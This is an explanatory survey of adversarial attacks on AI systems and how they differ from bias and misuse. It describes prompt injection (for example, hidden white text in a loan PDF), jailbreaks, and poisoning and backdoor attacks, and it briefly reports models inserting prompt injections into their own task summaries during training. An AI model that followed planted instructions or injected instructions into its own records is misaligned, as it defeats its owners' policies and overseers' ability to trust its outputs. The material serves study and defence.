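# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems, and how they differ from bias and misuse

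## How AI systems are built and what security means

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes the system violate the security policy set by the people entitled to set one. The attacker may alter the system's inputs, corrupt the data it relies on, tamper with the model itself, or extract information the system should not reveal. Bias is a systematic error or unfair disparity that arises without an attack, and misuse is harmful use of a system that is doing what its user asks. For example, a spam filter is biased if it keeps blocking legitimate mail from people who write in a second language. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through is attacking the filter, while a scammer who has a chatbot write the message is misusing the chatbot.

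Research on adversarial attacks began with spam filters. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a filter while leaving the message readable. Many later papers date the field from 2014, when attacks on image-recognition networks began to draw wide attention, but Biggio and Roli call that a misconception.

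### Models, parameters and training

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function, and training sets them. For example, a toy spam filter might give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and convert the total into a probability of spam with the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)). Suppose "prize" weighs +3, "free" +1, "meeting" −2 and "agenda" −3, and all other words weigh nothing. A message with "free" and "prize" totals 4, which gives a 98% chance of spam. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda" at the bottom, roughly as in the 2004 trick, the total drops to −1 and the chance to 27%, but the recipient can still read the offer of a free prize.

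A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the model's parameters. The developers collect messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and choose a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the model is on those examples. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the filter gives a real spam message a 90% chance of being spam, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3. The training algorithm, called gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With *D* for the training data and *w* for the parameters, training looks for a *w* that makes the loss *L*(*D*, *w*) small, usually with an extra term that discourages the model from fitting the quirks of its examples.

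An attacker who can add examples to the training data *D* can influence the parameters *w*. One who already knows *w* can instead hold the parameters fixed and search for the change to an input that increases the loss.

Deployment is the stage at which the trained model is used on new inputs. The parameters usually stay fixed from then on, but *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) points out that some organisations keep updating their models with new data, which means training continues after deployment.

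The spam filter is a predictive model, which outputs a label or a number. A generative model produces new content, such as text or images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference work on the subject, uses this division to organise its taxonomy of attacks. When it came out in March 2025, predictive systems still made up most industrial applications.

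### From language model to agent

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model assigns 44% to "all", 33% to "the" and 8% to "that" after "so long and thanks for". Software picks the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, producing a paragraph one token at a time. A language model can also classify text. To judge whether a review is favourable, the software can compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word after a suitable question.

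Training uses the same loss as the spam filter. If the next word in the text is "all", the loss at that point is about 0.8, and if it is "that", about 2.5. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct next word is already in the text. Most of the field, including lecturers at Vassar (2025), calls this self-supervised training.

Pretraining is this exercise on a very large scale. The model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Text in such quantities comes largely from the internet, where anyone can publish. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Developers typically show the model instructions paired with good responses, and then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences,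 then adjust the language model's parameters to favour outputs that the second model scores highly. Fine-tuning is partly meant to curb harmful outputs, but the model may already have gained the ability to produce them in pretraining, and some attacks aim to recover that ability.

After training, developers and users steer a language model mostly through its input, which does not change the model's parameters. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the chatbot adds the developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions on role and tone, before the question without showing it to the user. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks for the capital of France. The text the model continues starts with an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, followed by the question, with short markers showing where each part begins.

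Many applications also add documents to the model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds material that looks relevant to the question, perhaps in company files or on the web, and inserts it into the same text. The model therefore receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. Markers between the parts help somewhat, but they are also tokens, and the model treats them as boundaries only because it was trained to.

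An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a code terminal. The surrounding software describes the available tools in the model's input. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, such as to search a mailbox, the software carries it out and appends the result to the text. The model continues from there, and the process repeats until the task is done. An agent whose output has been manipulated may therefore have already sent an email, whereas a chatbot would only have displayed a bad answer.

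Security writers distinguish the model from the system. Musser and colleagues use "AI model" for the parameters alone and "AI system" for the whole assembly, including preprocessing software, sensors, logical rules and hardware. An attacker can subvert the system without changing the model's parameters.

### What there is to protect

Computer security conventionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The U.S. Code defines all three in its title *Public Printing and Documents*, which covers the information security of federal agencies. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. An attacker violates it by querying a hospital's model until the outputs reveal a patient's record from the training data. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. The standard AI example is a stop sign with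 a few stickers that a car's vision model classifies as a speed limit sign. Availability means timely and reliable access, which an attacker might disrupt by sending queries that demand so much computation that other users have to wait.

Integrity needs a somewhat broader definition to cover the stop sign example, because nobody has modified any information inside the car and the camera has accurately recorded the sign with its stickers. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an integrity violation by its result, as one in which the system performs badly against its intended objectives and its output serves the attacker's. They also write "privacy" where most security specialists would write "confidentiality". For generative systems, they add another attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use.

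These properties can be applied only once someone has decided who may see, change or use what. That decision is the security policy, and vulnerabilities are usually defined in terms of it. CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that permit "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Musser and colleagues adopt this definition for AI.

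CERT's definition of a vulnerability is broader than the everyday idea of a software bug. Its list of causes includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as defects. A chatbot whose code works as its programmers intended can still be open to attack because it was designed to mix web pages with instructions. The definition also covers violations of implicit policies, not just explicit ones such as a bank's written rule that its assistant must never reveal one customer's balance to another. A carmaker may have an implicit policy that stickers on a stop sign must not cause its cars to classify it as a speed limit sign, even if nobody wrote that down.

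### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker who can flip bits in a model's parameters, for instance, will defeat any defence that deals only with altered images. So a designer has to make a more limited claim, such as that the system withstands any change to an image that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on machines acting in the physical world, points out that attack success rates under different threat models are not comparable. If one attack succeeds 90% of the time for somebody who can rewrite the training data, and another succeeds 30% of the time for somebody who can only send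 queries, the figures do not show which system is weaker.

An attacker aims to violate one of the properties above, but often has a narrower goal. A spammer, for example, wants spam to pass as legitimate mail and gains nothing when legitimate mail is marked as spam. Biggio and Roli also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at particular inputs or users, from indiscriminate attacks, which aim at any input or user.

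Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, the model's architecture and its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about these and may only be able to send queries and see the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. An attacker might know what type of model a company uses but not its parameters, and could then gather similar data, train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and try that attack on the company's system. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing at all. Someone attacking an image classifier at least knows that its inputs are pixels, and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on.

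Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that any customer gets. But Carlini and colleagues tell designers to assume that an attacker has complete knowledge of the defence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, which says that a security mechanism should hold up even if its workings are public, and that any secret should be small and easy to replace, like a key. The two positions are compatible because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, though the reverse is not always true.

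Capability is what the attacker can do, as opposed to what the attacker knows. For language models and other generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities: sending queries, altering external resources that the system takes in (web pages, shared documents), inserting or changing training data, and modifying the parameters. For predictive models, they add control over the inputs at deployment, which the spammer has, and control over the training algorithm's source code. Knowledge doesn't always bring capability. When a company publishes a model's parameters, everyone gains white-box knowledge of the model and can modify their own copy, but publication doesn't let them change the copy that a hospital is running.

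The table below follows their taxonomy and sorts the main attack families by what the attacker controls. It lists prompt injection for all three properties because it can make an assistant leak a file, give a false summary or stop working.

| What the attacker controls | Attack family | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to a predictive model | Evasion: altering an input so that the model misjudges it | Integrity |
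| Queries to a deployed model | Model extraction: copying the model's parameters or behaviour | Confidentiality |
| Queries to a deployed model | Membership inference: working out whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality |
| Queries to a deployed model | Energy-latency attack: using up computation | Availability |
| The user's own text to a language model | Jailbreak: getting output that the developer has restricted | The owner's limits on use (misuse enablement) |
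| The user's own text to a language model | Direct prompt injection: overriding the developer's instructions | Integrity, confidentiality or availability |
| External resources | Indirect prompt injection: planting instructions in material the system takes in | Integrity, confidentiality or availability |
| Training data | Data poisoning: corrupting what the model learns | Integrity or availability |
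| Training data and later inputs | Backdoor: hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | Integrity; in generative systems also confidentiality |
| Parameters | Model poisoning: altering the model directly | Integrity or availability |

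## What makes a harm an attack on an AI system

Suppose a bank uses two AI systems to handle loan applications. A scoring model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and an assistant built on a language model reads applicants' documents and writes a recommendation for the loan officer. Three things then go wrong. The scoring model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from others. An employee has the assistant write fraudulent letters that trick customers into paying invented fees. An applicant with a poor repayment record uploads a PDF with an instruction to recommend approval, in white text on a white background, and the assistant follows it.

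The biased score and the hidden text both lead to a wrong decision about a loan, but they differ in intent. The applicant was trying to get the wrong decision, while nobody wanted the scoring model to turn away people who would have repaid. The employee also acted with intent, but used an assistant that was working normally, whereas the applicant targeted the assistant itself.

The employee also broke rules, such as the law against fraud, so it matters whose rule was broken and what it covers. The law against fraud governs people, while the applicant broke a possibly implicit rule about the assistant itself, that it should treat an applicant's documents as evidence and not as a source of instructions. A harm can therefore be classified by asking whether someone is trying to cause the outcome, whether the system is the target or the tool, and whose policy the act breaks.

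An AI system can be both a target and a tool in the same incident. This would have been true of the bank's assistant if the bank had set it to refuse to write to customers and the employee had found a wording that got around the refusal.

### Published definitions

Most published definitions start from intent. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) defines a failure as intentional when an active adversary is trying to subvert the system to get a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm, and as unintentional when the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe result. The taxonomy, developed jointly by Microsoft and Harvard, has 11 intentional failures, including altered inputs and poisoned training data, and 6 unintentional ones, including side effects, incomplete testing, and ordinary corruption of an image by fog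 or noise.

Bias is on neither list. It could arguably go on the unintentional one, since a scoring model can do exactly what its training rewarded and still be unfair. The omission therefore probably reflects the taxonomy's purpose rather than a view about what bias is.

For each intentional failure, Siva Kumar and colleagues also ask whether the attacker violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. They answer no for 7 of the 11. In one of their examples, researchers recovered a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes, and a legitimate customer could have sent each query. The bank's applicant didn't break in either, because the bank asks applicants to upload documents. The question about policy has to be broader than a question about access, because requiring unauthorised entry would exclude most of the list.

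*Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an attack as an attempt either to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. An applicant whose hidden text failed to sway the assistant would still have made such an attempt. But the glossary also defines an attacker as someone who acts with malicious intent, which seems too strict. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive posts, some of them just for amusement. Siva Kumar and colleagues list Tay as a case of poisoning, because it learned from its conversations. Someone who makes a chatbot misbehave for fun acts deliberately but without much malice, and leaves the developer with the same problem as someone who does it out of spite.

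*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines an AI attack as the purposeful manipulation of an AI system with the end goal of making it malfunction. This definition is too narrow in a different way, because it leaves out cases like the BigML credit model, which kept scoring customers normally after researchers copied it. Vassilev and colleagues avoid the problem by defining integrity and availability attacks as deliberate interference with a system and counting leaks of restricted information as another kind of attack. They exclude inaccuracy and other flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

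The Belfer Center report also has a good test case for the question of whose policy counts. Researchers have designed glasses that make facial recognition less reliable. A kidnapper could wear them to hide from police cameras, and a Uighur in Xinjiang could wear them to escape surveillance by the Chinese state. In the Uighur's case, the report puts "attack" in quotation marks and treats the act as protecting religious freedom.

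It seems simpler to call both acts attacks. An attack violates the policy of the people entitled to set it, and "entitled" can be read legally or morally. On the legal reading, both wearers attack a system that belongs to somebody else, which leaves open whether either is justified. An engineer can then classify the act without first deciding whether the government is legitimate. But "attack" no longer implies blame, which may surprise people who see the word in a news report.

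### Safety and security

Research on accidental failures is usually called AI safety, and research on attacks is usually called AI security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) want to keep the two terms distinct in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define a system as safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. A system is secure if people who deliberately attack its data, its algorithms or the way it runs can't compromise its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

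A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between an accidental error and an attack. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short value computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it on arrival. In a toy version, the checksum is the last digit of the sum of the digits. Alice orders a payment of 250 and adds a 7. If noise turns the 250 into 280, Bob gets 0 instead of 7 and rejects the message. But Eve, who wants the payment to be 950, can change both the amount and the checksum, which is now 4, and Bob will find nothing wrong. Real checksums are more elaborate, but anyone who knows the formula can still compute them.

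To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code. This is also a short value computed from the message, but the computation uses a secret key that only Alice and Bob have. Eve can't produce the right value for 950 without the key.

The analogy shows how a safeguard that works well against accidents can be useless against an adversary. It's a less helpful guide to what AI developers should do next, because they have nothing as good as an authentication code. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

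Lin and colleagues put bias under safety and split misuse between safety and security. Relying on a chatbot's wrong medical advice is a safety matter, while using prompt injection to get malicious code out of a chatbot is a security matter. The bank employee's letters don't fit either definition very well, since the harm was intended but nobody attacked the assistant. Lin and colleagues do list preventing intentional misuse among the tasks of security, but their definition of security mentions only attacks on the system.

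Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security mainly by what needs protection. Safety typically means preventing a system from harming the outside world, while security means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. By this distinction, the fraudulent letters are clearly a safety problem. The hidden text starts as a security failure and becomes a safety problem as well if the resulting loan ruins someone.

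Qi and colleagues describe these as historical tendencies, because researchers don't agree on the terms. Some treat adversarial attacks as an AI safety problem, while others treat safety as part of security. Funders have tended to separate the two. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on that subject.

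This disagreement can affect policy, because a policymaker used to the narrower meaning of "AI safety" may leave attacks out of rules that researchers meant to cover them. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for managing the risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five in a discussion of AI security. The distinction is harder to make in international talks, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both "safety" and "security".

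### The argument for a separate class

Whatever name the field goes by, the case for treating attacks as their own class of problem can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. In an attack, someone selects the input, data or route that will cause a failure, and adapts when a defence gets in the way.
2. The attack makes the system fail its owner or user.
3. Bias lacks the feature in premise 1, and misuse lacks the feature in premise 2.
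4. Because of these differences, attacks need different remedies from bias and misuse.

It follows that someone who wants to prevent attacks can't simply rely on the remedies for the other two.

Premise 1 changes how one should estimate risk. Suppose an odd payslip layout makes the bank's assistant recommend approval regardless of income, and one honest applicant in a million uses it. With 100,000 applications a year, the bank should expect the error about once in ten years, and might reasonably ignore it. But an applicant who discovers the layout can trigger the error every time. Qi and colleagues make the same point about a fault that occurs once in a million ordinary uses but that an attacker can trigger at will.

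Preventing accidents and defending against attacks involve minimising different quantities. Let *L*(*x*, *w*) be the loss on an input *x* when the model's parameters are *w*. Researchers working on accidents mostly look for a *w* that makes the average loss small over the inputs the system is likely to meet. Those working on attacks try to make the maximum loss small over all the inputs an attacker could submit. A model can have a very low average loss and a very high maximum loss, because one bad input among millions hardly changes the average.

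The average is also easier to estimate from past records. Accidents tend to recur at fairly stable rates, whereas an attacker who learns that the bank now scans for white text will try something else.

Premise 2 needs to mention both owners and users because they can be on opposite sides of an attack. The hidden text makes the assistant fail its owner, the bank. But Siva Kumar and colleagues list an attack in which a malicious provider sells a customer a model and then uses it to recover the customer's private training data. If the bank had bought its scoring model from such a provider, the provider would be the attacker and the bank the victim.

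Premises 3 and 4 are more open to dispute. An attacker can exploit a bias, and a jailbreak looks like both misuse and an attack, so the boundaries in premise 3 may not be clear. On premise 4, the Belfer Center report argues that developers can't patch these weaknesses as they would patch a bug, but some remedies may still work for both accidents and attacks.

### When the intent is missing or unknown

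An obvious objection is that this relies heavily on intent, when the same input can arise by accident. Willison (2024), in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, describes a chatbot built to answer questions from software documentation. Asked for the meaning of life, it answered in the character of a witty gerbil. The documentation didn't cover the topic, but the search component returned the closest match, a set of release notes. These contained an example command that prompted a model to pretend to be a gerbil, and the chatbot treated the example as an instruction.

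Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection attack. If attacks are deliberate, "accidental attack" is a contradiction, but the mechanism is the same as in the bank's PDF. For example, an honest applicant who works in software could enclose a work sample that happens to include a line about recommending approval.

Even when someone clearly wrote the text on purpose, their purpose may be hard to tell. In April 2026 Google described a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a monthly archive of two to three billion web pages. Most of the matches from a simple search were harmless, often research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google had its Gemini model classify the intent behind suspicious passages and people check the results. The remaining passages included pranks, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of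 injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files. Some site owners had only added instructions to make AI summaries more useful to their readers. They were deliberately steering someone else's assistant, but it's not obvious that its user would object.

Other kinds of models may have no text to examine. According to the Belfer Center report, it can be difficult or impossible to tell whether a neural network is under attack or just performing badly. Its example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the car's AI failed to detect a person in the road. An attack isn't needed to explain the crash, but one could have caused the same failure.

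Sometimes it's also unclear who would have the intent. Willison reported in 2026 that OpenAI had found some of its models, during training, putting prompt injections into their own summaries. Agents write these summaries when they run out of room for the full record of a task, then continue from them. No outsider was involved, so whether this counts as an attack depends on whether a model can act deliberately in the relevant sense, which the definitions above don't settle.

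The best reply is that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone exploits it. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* covers weaknesses that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". The entry *threat source* also covers accidental triggers, and one version mentions natural disasters and human error. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, the source of the security-policy definition, doesn't require that anyone has exploited the weakness or tried to. The bank's assistant was therefore vulnerable from the day it went into use. Intent is needed to classify incidents, for instance when the bank decides whether to report an applicant to the police, but not to classify weaknesses.

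This reply depends on a fairly narrow definition of a vulnerability, though. The broadest definition in NIST's glossary is a weakness that can be exploited or triggered to produce an adverse effect. That would include a biased scoring model, so it wouldn't distinguish bias from security problems. CERT's definition keeps the distinction because it refers to a security policy, which doesn't normally include rules about treating groups of borrowers fairly.

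Accidents can expose the same weakness as attacks, but attacks are a separate class because they set a different standard for a repair. If the honest software developer's work sample had caused the trouble, the bank could block that particular phrase and probably not see the problem again for years, since honest applicants have no reason to look for a way round the filter. An applicant who badly wants a loan does have a reason, so blocking one phrase may not be enough. The bank often doesn't need to know the intent behind a particular PDF, but to choose an adequate repair it must ask whether anyone would gain from defeating it.

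## How attacks differ from bias and accidental failure

The bank in the loan example could measure ordinary error, bias and exposure to attack with one loss function, averaged in different ways. Let *x* be a loan application, *y* the right decision on it and *w* the scoring model's parameters. For simplicity, let the loss *L*(*x*, *y*, *w*) be 1 when the model's decision is wrong and 0 when it is right.

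Average risk is the expected loss over the applications that arrive naturally. With this loss, it is just the error rate:

*R*(*w*) = E[*L*(*x*, *y*, *w*)]

Group risk, *R*(*w*; *g*), is the same average taken over only the applicants from group *g*. Bias appears as a difference in risk between two groups, *R*(*w*; *a*) − *R*(*w*; *b*).

Adversarial risk allows for applicants who change what they submit. If *S*(*x*) is the set of versions of *x* that an applicant could send in, including the original, then

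*A*(*w*) = E[max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of *L*(*x′*, *y*, *w*)]

The formula takes the worst version of each application, then averages over applications. The right decision *y* stays fixed because rewording a job title doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. The threat model determines what *S*(*x*) contains. For instance, applicants might be able to describe their jobs in their own words but not to alter an income that the bank checks with their employer.

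Suppose the bank tests the model on 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and the model gets 20 wrong in each half. The average risk is 4% and the gap between men and women is zero. But suppose that for 300 of the applications, including those 40, some wording of the job title leads to a wrong decision. The adversarial risk is 30%. The bank would not have learned this from the error rate or the fairness audit, because both used the applications as people had honestly written them.

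A model that does well on security isn't necessarily fair either. Since applicants can always leave an application unaltered, *A*(*w*) is never lower than *R*(*w*), so a low adversarial risk guarantees a low error rate overall, but not for every group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the model could wrongly reject half of that group, decide correctly for everyone else and still have an error rate of 1%. If no rewording changes any decision, its adversarial risk is also 1%.

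Fairness audits often compare decisions instead of errors. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) divides the rate of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the advantaged one. If the bank approves 42% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. But approval rates, like error rates, are averages over natural applicants, so an auditor would learn no more about attacks from a ratio of 1 than from equal error rates.

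### How an attacker finds a rare failure

An attacker can find a rare failure just by trying often enough. If a fraction *p* of natural inputs cause a failure, the chance of finding at least one in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a failure occurs on one input in 10,000, a user who sends ten inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. An attacker has an even chance after about 6,900 tries and about a 99.995% chance after 100,000.

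This holds only if the tries are independent, and in practice they may not be. If all 100,000 inputs are near-copies of one another, they may all fail for the same reason. The bank would also notice 100,000 loan applications from one person, though a spam filter or public chatbot might well receive that many automated queries. On the other hand, most attackers don't guess blindly, because they can learn from each answer.

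Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result showing that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, however small, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. They still recommend testing before release, because it can make such a prompt too hard for many attackers to find.

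### Tay

When Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, its similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. An estimate of average risk based on those conversations would have been very low. Microsoft took Tay offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist. Some of Tay's users were trying to make it fail, although the comparison with Xiaoice is imperfect because the two chatbots had different users on different platforms.

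Tay's output alone looks like bias, and a chatbot trained on ordinary internet text might well produce similar posts. The incident was an attack because some users set out to get those posts, and Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Tay posted many of the worst tweets because users told it to repeat after them. Others were answers to plain questions, such as whether the Holocaust had happened.

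The formula for *A*(*w*) covers only part of this, because it holds the parameters fixed while the attacker varies the input. Tay also learned from its conversations, so users could change its later behaviour towards everyone. Let *w*(*D* + *P*) be the parameters after training on the original data *D* plus the attacker's examples *P*. The risk from poisoning is then the largest value of *R*(*w*(*D* + *P*)) over all sets *P* the attacker can add.

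A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and it got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second that somebody was too fast and should take a rest. Unlike this accident, the earlier offensive posts came from people who could work around a safeguard. Microsoft had given Tay canned answers on some sensitive subjects, including the police killing of Eric Garner in New York, and users got it to write offensive posts about others.

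### Attacks that cause or exploit bias

An attacker can also set out to make a model discriminate, and Solans and colleagues designed a poisoning attack to do this. They relabel a set of test cases, giving everyone in the disadvantaged group the favourable outcome and everyone in the advantaged group the unfavourable one. They then search for training examples that make the model as wrong as possible on this relabelled set. A model that gets every case wrong favours the advantaged group every time.

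They tried the attack on COMPAS data, which records whether 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, were rearrested within two years. Unfairness rose as they added more poisoned examples, while accuracy fell less sharply. When the attacker had to use a substitute model, the results became erratic once poisoned examples passed about 20%, and accuracy sometimes dropped enough for the developer to notice. An ordinary poisoning attack, which aims only to reduce accuracy, had much less effect on fairness.

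In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020), Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues found the same contrast on data about credit, reoffending and drug use. In one of their attacks, if women are the disadvantaged group, the attacker picks a woman with good credit and adds fake records of nearly identical women with bad credit to the training data. The attacker also picks a man with bad credit and adds fake records of nearly identical men with good credit. A model trained on this data tends to approve more men and fewer women. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might do this to profit from biased loan decisions, or to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair.

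Both sets of experiments used small datasets, and in some of Mehrabi and colleagues' tests the attacker added as many fake records as there were real ones, which few attackers could do in practice. Still, the experiments show that a developer who watches only for a drop in accuracy could miss this kind of attack.

A fairness audit might catch the damage but wouldn't reveal the cause. Solans and colleagues point out that a similar disparity can arise when annotators keep making honest mistakes labelling images of people with a certain skin colour. Correcting the labels and retraining the annotators may be enough to fix honest mistakes. A saboteur will probably send more bad data, so the developer also has to control who can contribute. The technique alone doesn't make it an attack, since other researchers have used similar methods to add "antidote" examples that make a model fairer.

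An attack can exploit bias that a system already has. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) attacked a classifier that flags sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, without access to its training data or parameters. They used an automated search to find changes to face photographs, such as in brightness or colour, that made the classifier respond differently to different demographic groups. Their software applies such a change to a photograph, sends it to the classifier and uses the response to guess the person's group. An image filter can thus be used to sort people by demographic group without its owner realising.

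Training such a tool from scratch would often be easier, but Cerreta and Costa note that their method lets the attacker use someone else's computing power and shift the blame to its owner. They also argue that cleaning up the inputs would leave the underlying bias in place. If so, reducing the bias would improve security as well as fairness.

### Failures without an attacker

Classifiers also misjudge some photographs that nobody has altered. Siva Kumar and colleagues call these natural adversarial examples and list them among unintentional failures. The average risk *R*(*w*) already includes these errors, and the difference *A*(*w*) − *R*(*w*) measures only the extra risk from altering inputs. But unaltered photographs can also be used in an attack. A person who searches through thousands of them for one that gets past an image filter, and then posts it, has attacked the filter by selection.

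An innocent person can accidentally set off a backdoor that an attacker has planted. *FIDA* (2026), a study of attacks on face-analysis models, covers backdoors triggered by ordinary features such as glasses, facial hair or lip colour. Some people will have the trigger feature without knowing that it is one, so they can cause errors without attacking the system themselves. How common these features are may vary with age, culture or skin tone, so the accidental errors could fall more heavily on some groups, though the study hasn't yet measured how often they occur.

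With some changes of appearance, the person's intent may be the only difference between an attack and ordinary use. A 16-year-old might wear lipstick to a party or to get past an online age check. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) measured how often such changes flip the result of an age check. On average across the models tested, beard stubble flipped the result for 24% of Indian subjects, 23.7% of Black subjects and 17.7% of White subjects. Every change flipped the result more often for women than for men.

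### Unequal protection

These differences are a bias in how easy people are to impersonate or misjudge, which can be written as a gap between groups in *A*(*w*; *g*), the adversarial risk for group *g*. The gap exists even if nobody attacks the system, but an attacker who can choose which group to target, or which group's appearance to imitate, will tend to choose the one with the highest risk.

Adversarial training, a common defence in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs, doesn't necessarily close such gaps. It aims to make *A*(*w*) small, but *A*(*w*) is an average and can hide a badly protected group, just as the error rate can. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) argues that this averaging is a likely reason for unequal protection, because the training treats all classes alike even though some are much harder to tell apart.

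Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, measured the problem in 17 models that developers had trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image they computed a lower bound on how much an attacker would have to change it to alter the model's answer. A model's overall score is the average of its class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class:

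overall score = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (score of class *k*)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of images in class *k* and *N* is the total. Cats were the least protected class in 13 of the models and dogs in the other four, while cars were the best protected in 10. Shah and colleagues think this is probably because cats and dogs look alike, rather than because of the models' training.

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to be more unequal, but this depends heavily on how one measures inequality. They subtract the worst class's score from the best class's. The model with the widest gap scores 0.652 for cars and 0.218 for cats. The model with the narrowest gap scores no higher than 0.158 for any class, so the more unequal model scores higher even for cats. They also report a Gini coefficient for each model, which measures inequality relative to the average. By that measure, the five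 models with the highest overall scores are the five most equal. The stronger defences seem to have helped the weak classes too, though by a smaller absolute amount than the strong ones.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, two of the five models tested had at least one class with a score of zero. An image scores zero if the model misclassifies it even before anyone has changed it, so a class that scores zero is probably one that the model hardly ever recognises. That would be a problem of ordinary accuracy rather than a lack of protection against attackers.

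*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several training methods that developers can use to try to even out the protection. Some give certain classes more weight in the loss or adjust the simulated attacks for each class. Another concentrates on whichever class is doing worst, which in the notation above means trying to minimise the largest *A*(*w*; *g*) instead of the average.

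### The common-cause objection

Several participants in the 2022 workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report thought that AI vulnerabilities may in some ways resemble algorithmic bias more than they resemble traditional software flaws. Bias often comes from poor data, design choices and decisions about which risks to accept. AI vulnerabilities similarly generally come from how training data interacts with a training algorithm, and developers may have to retrain the model to remove them.

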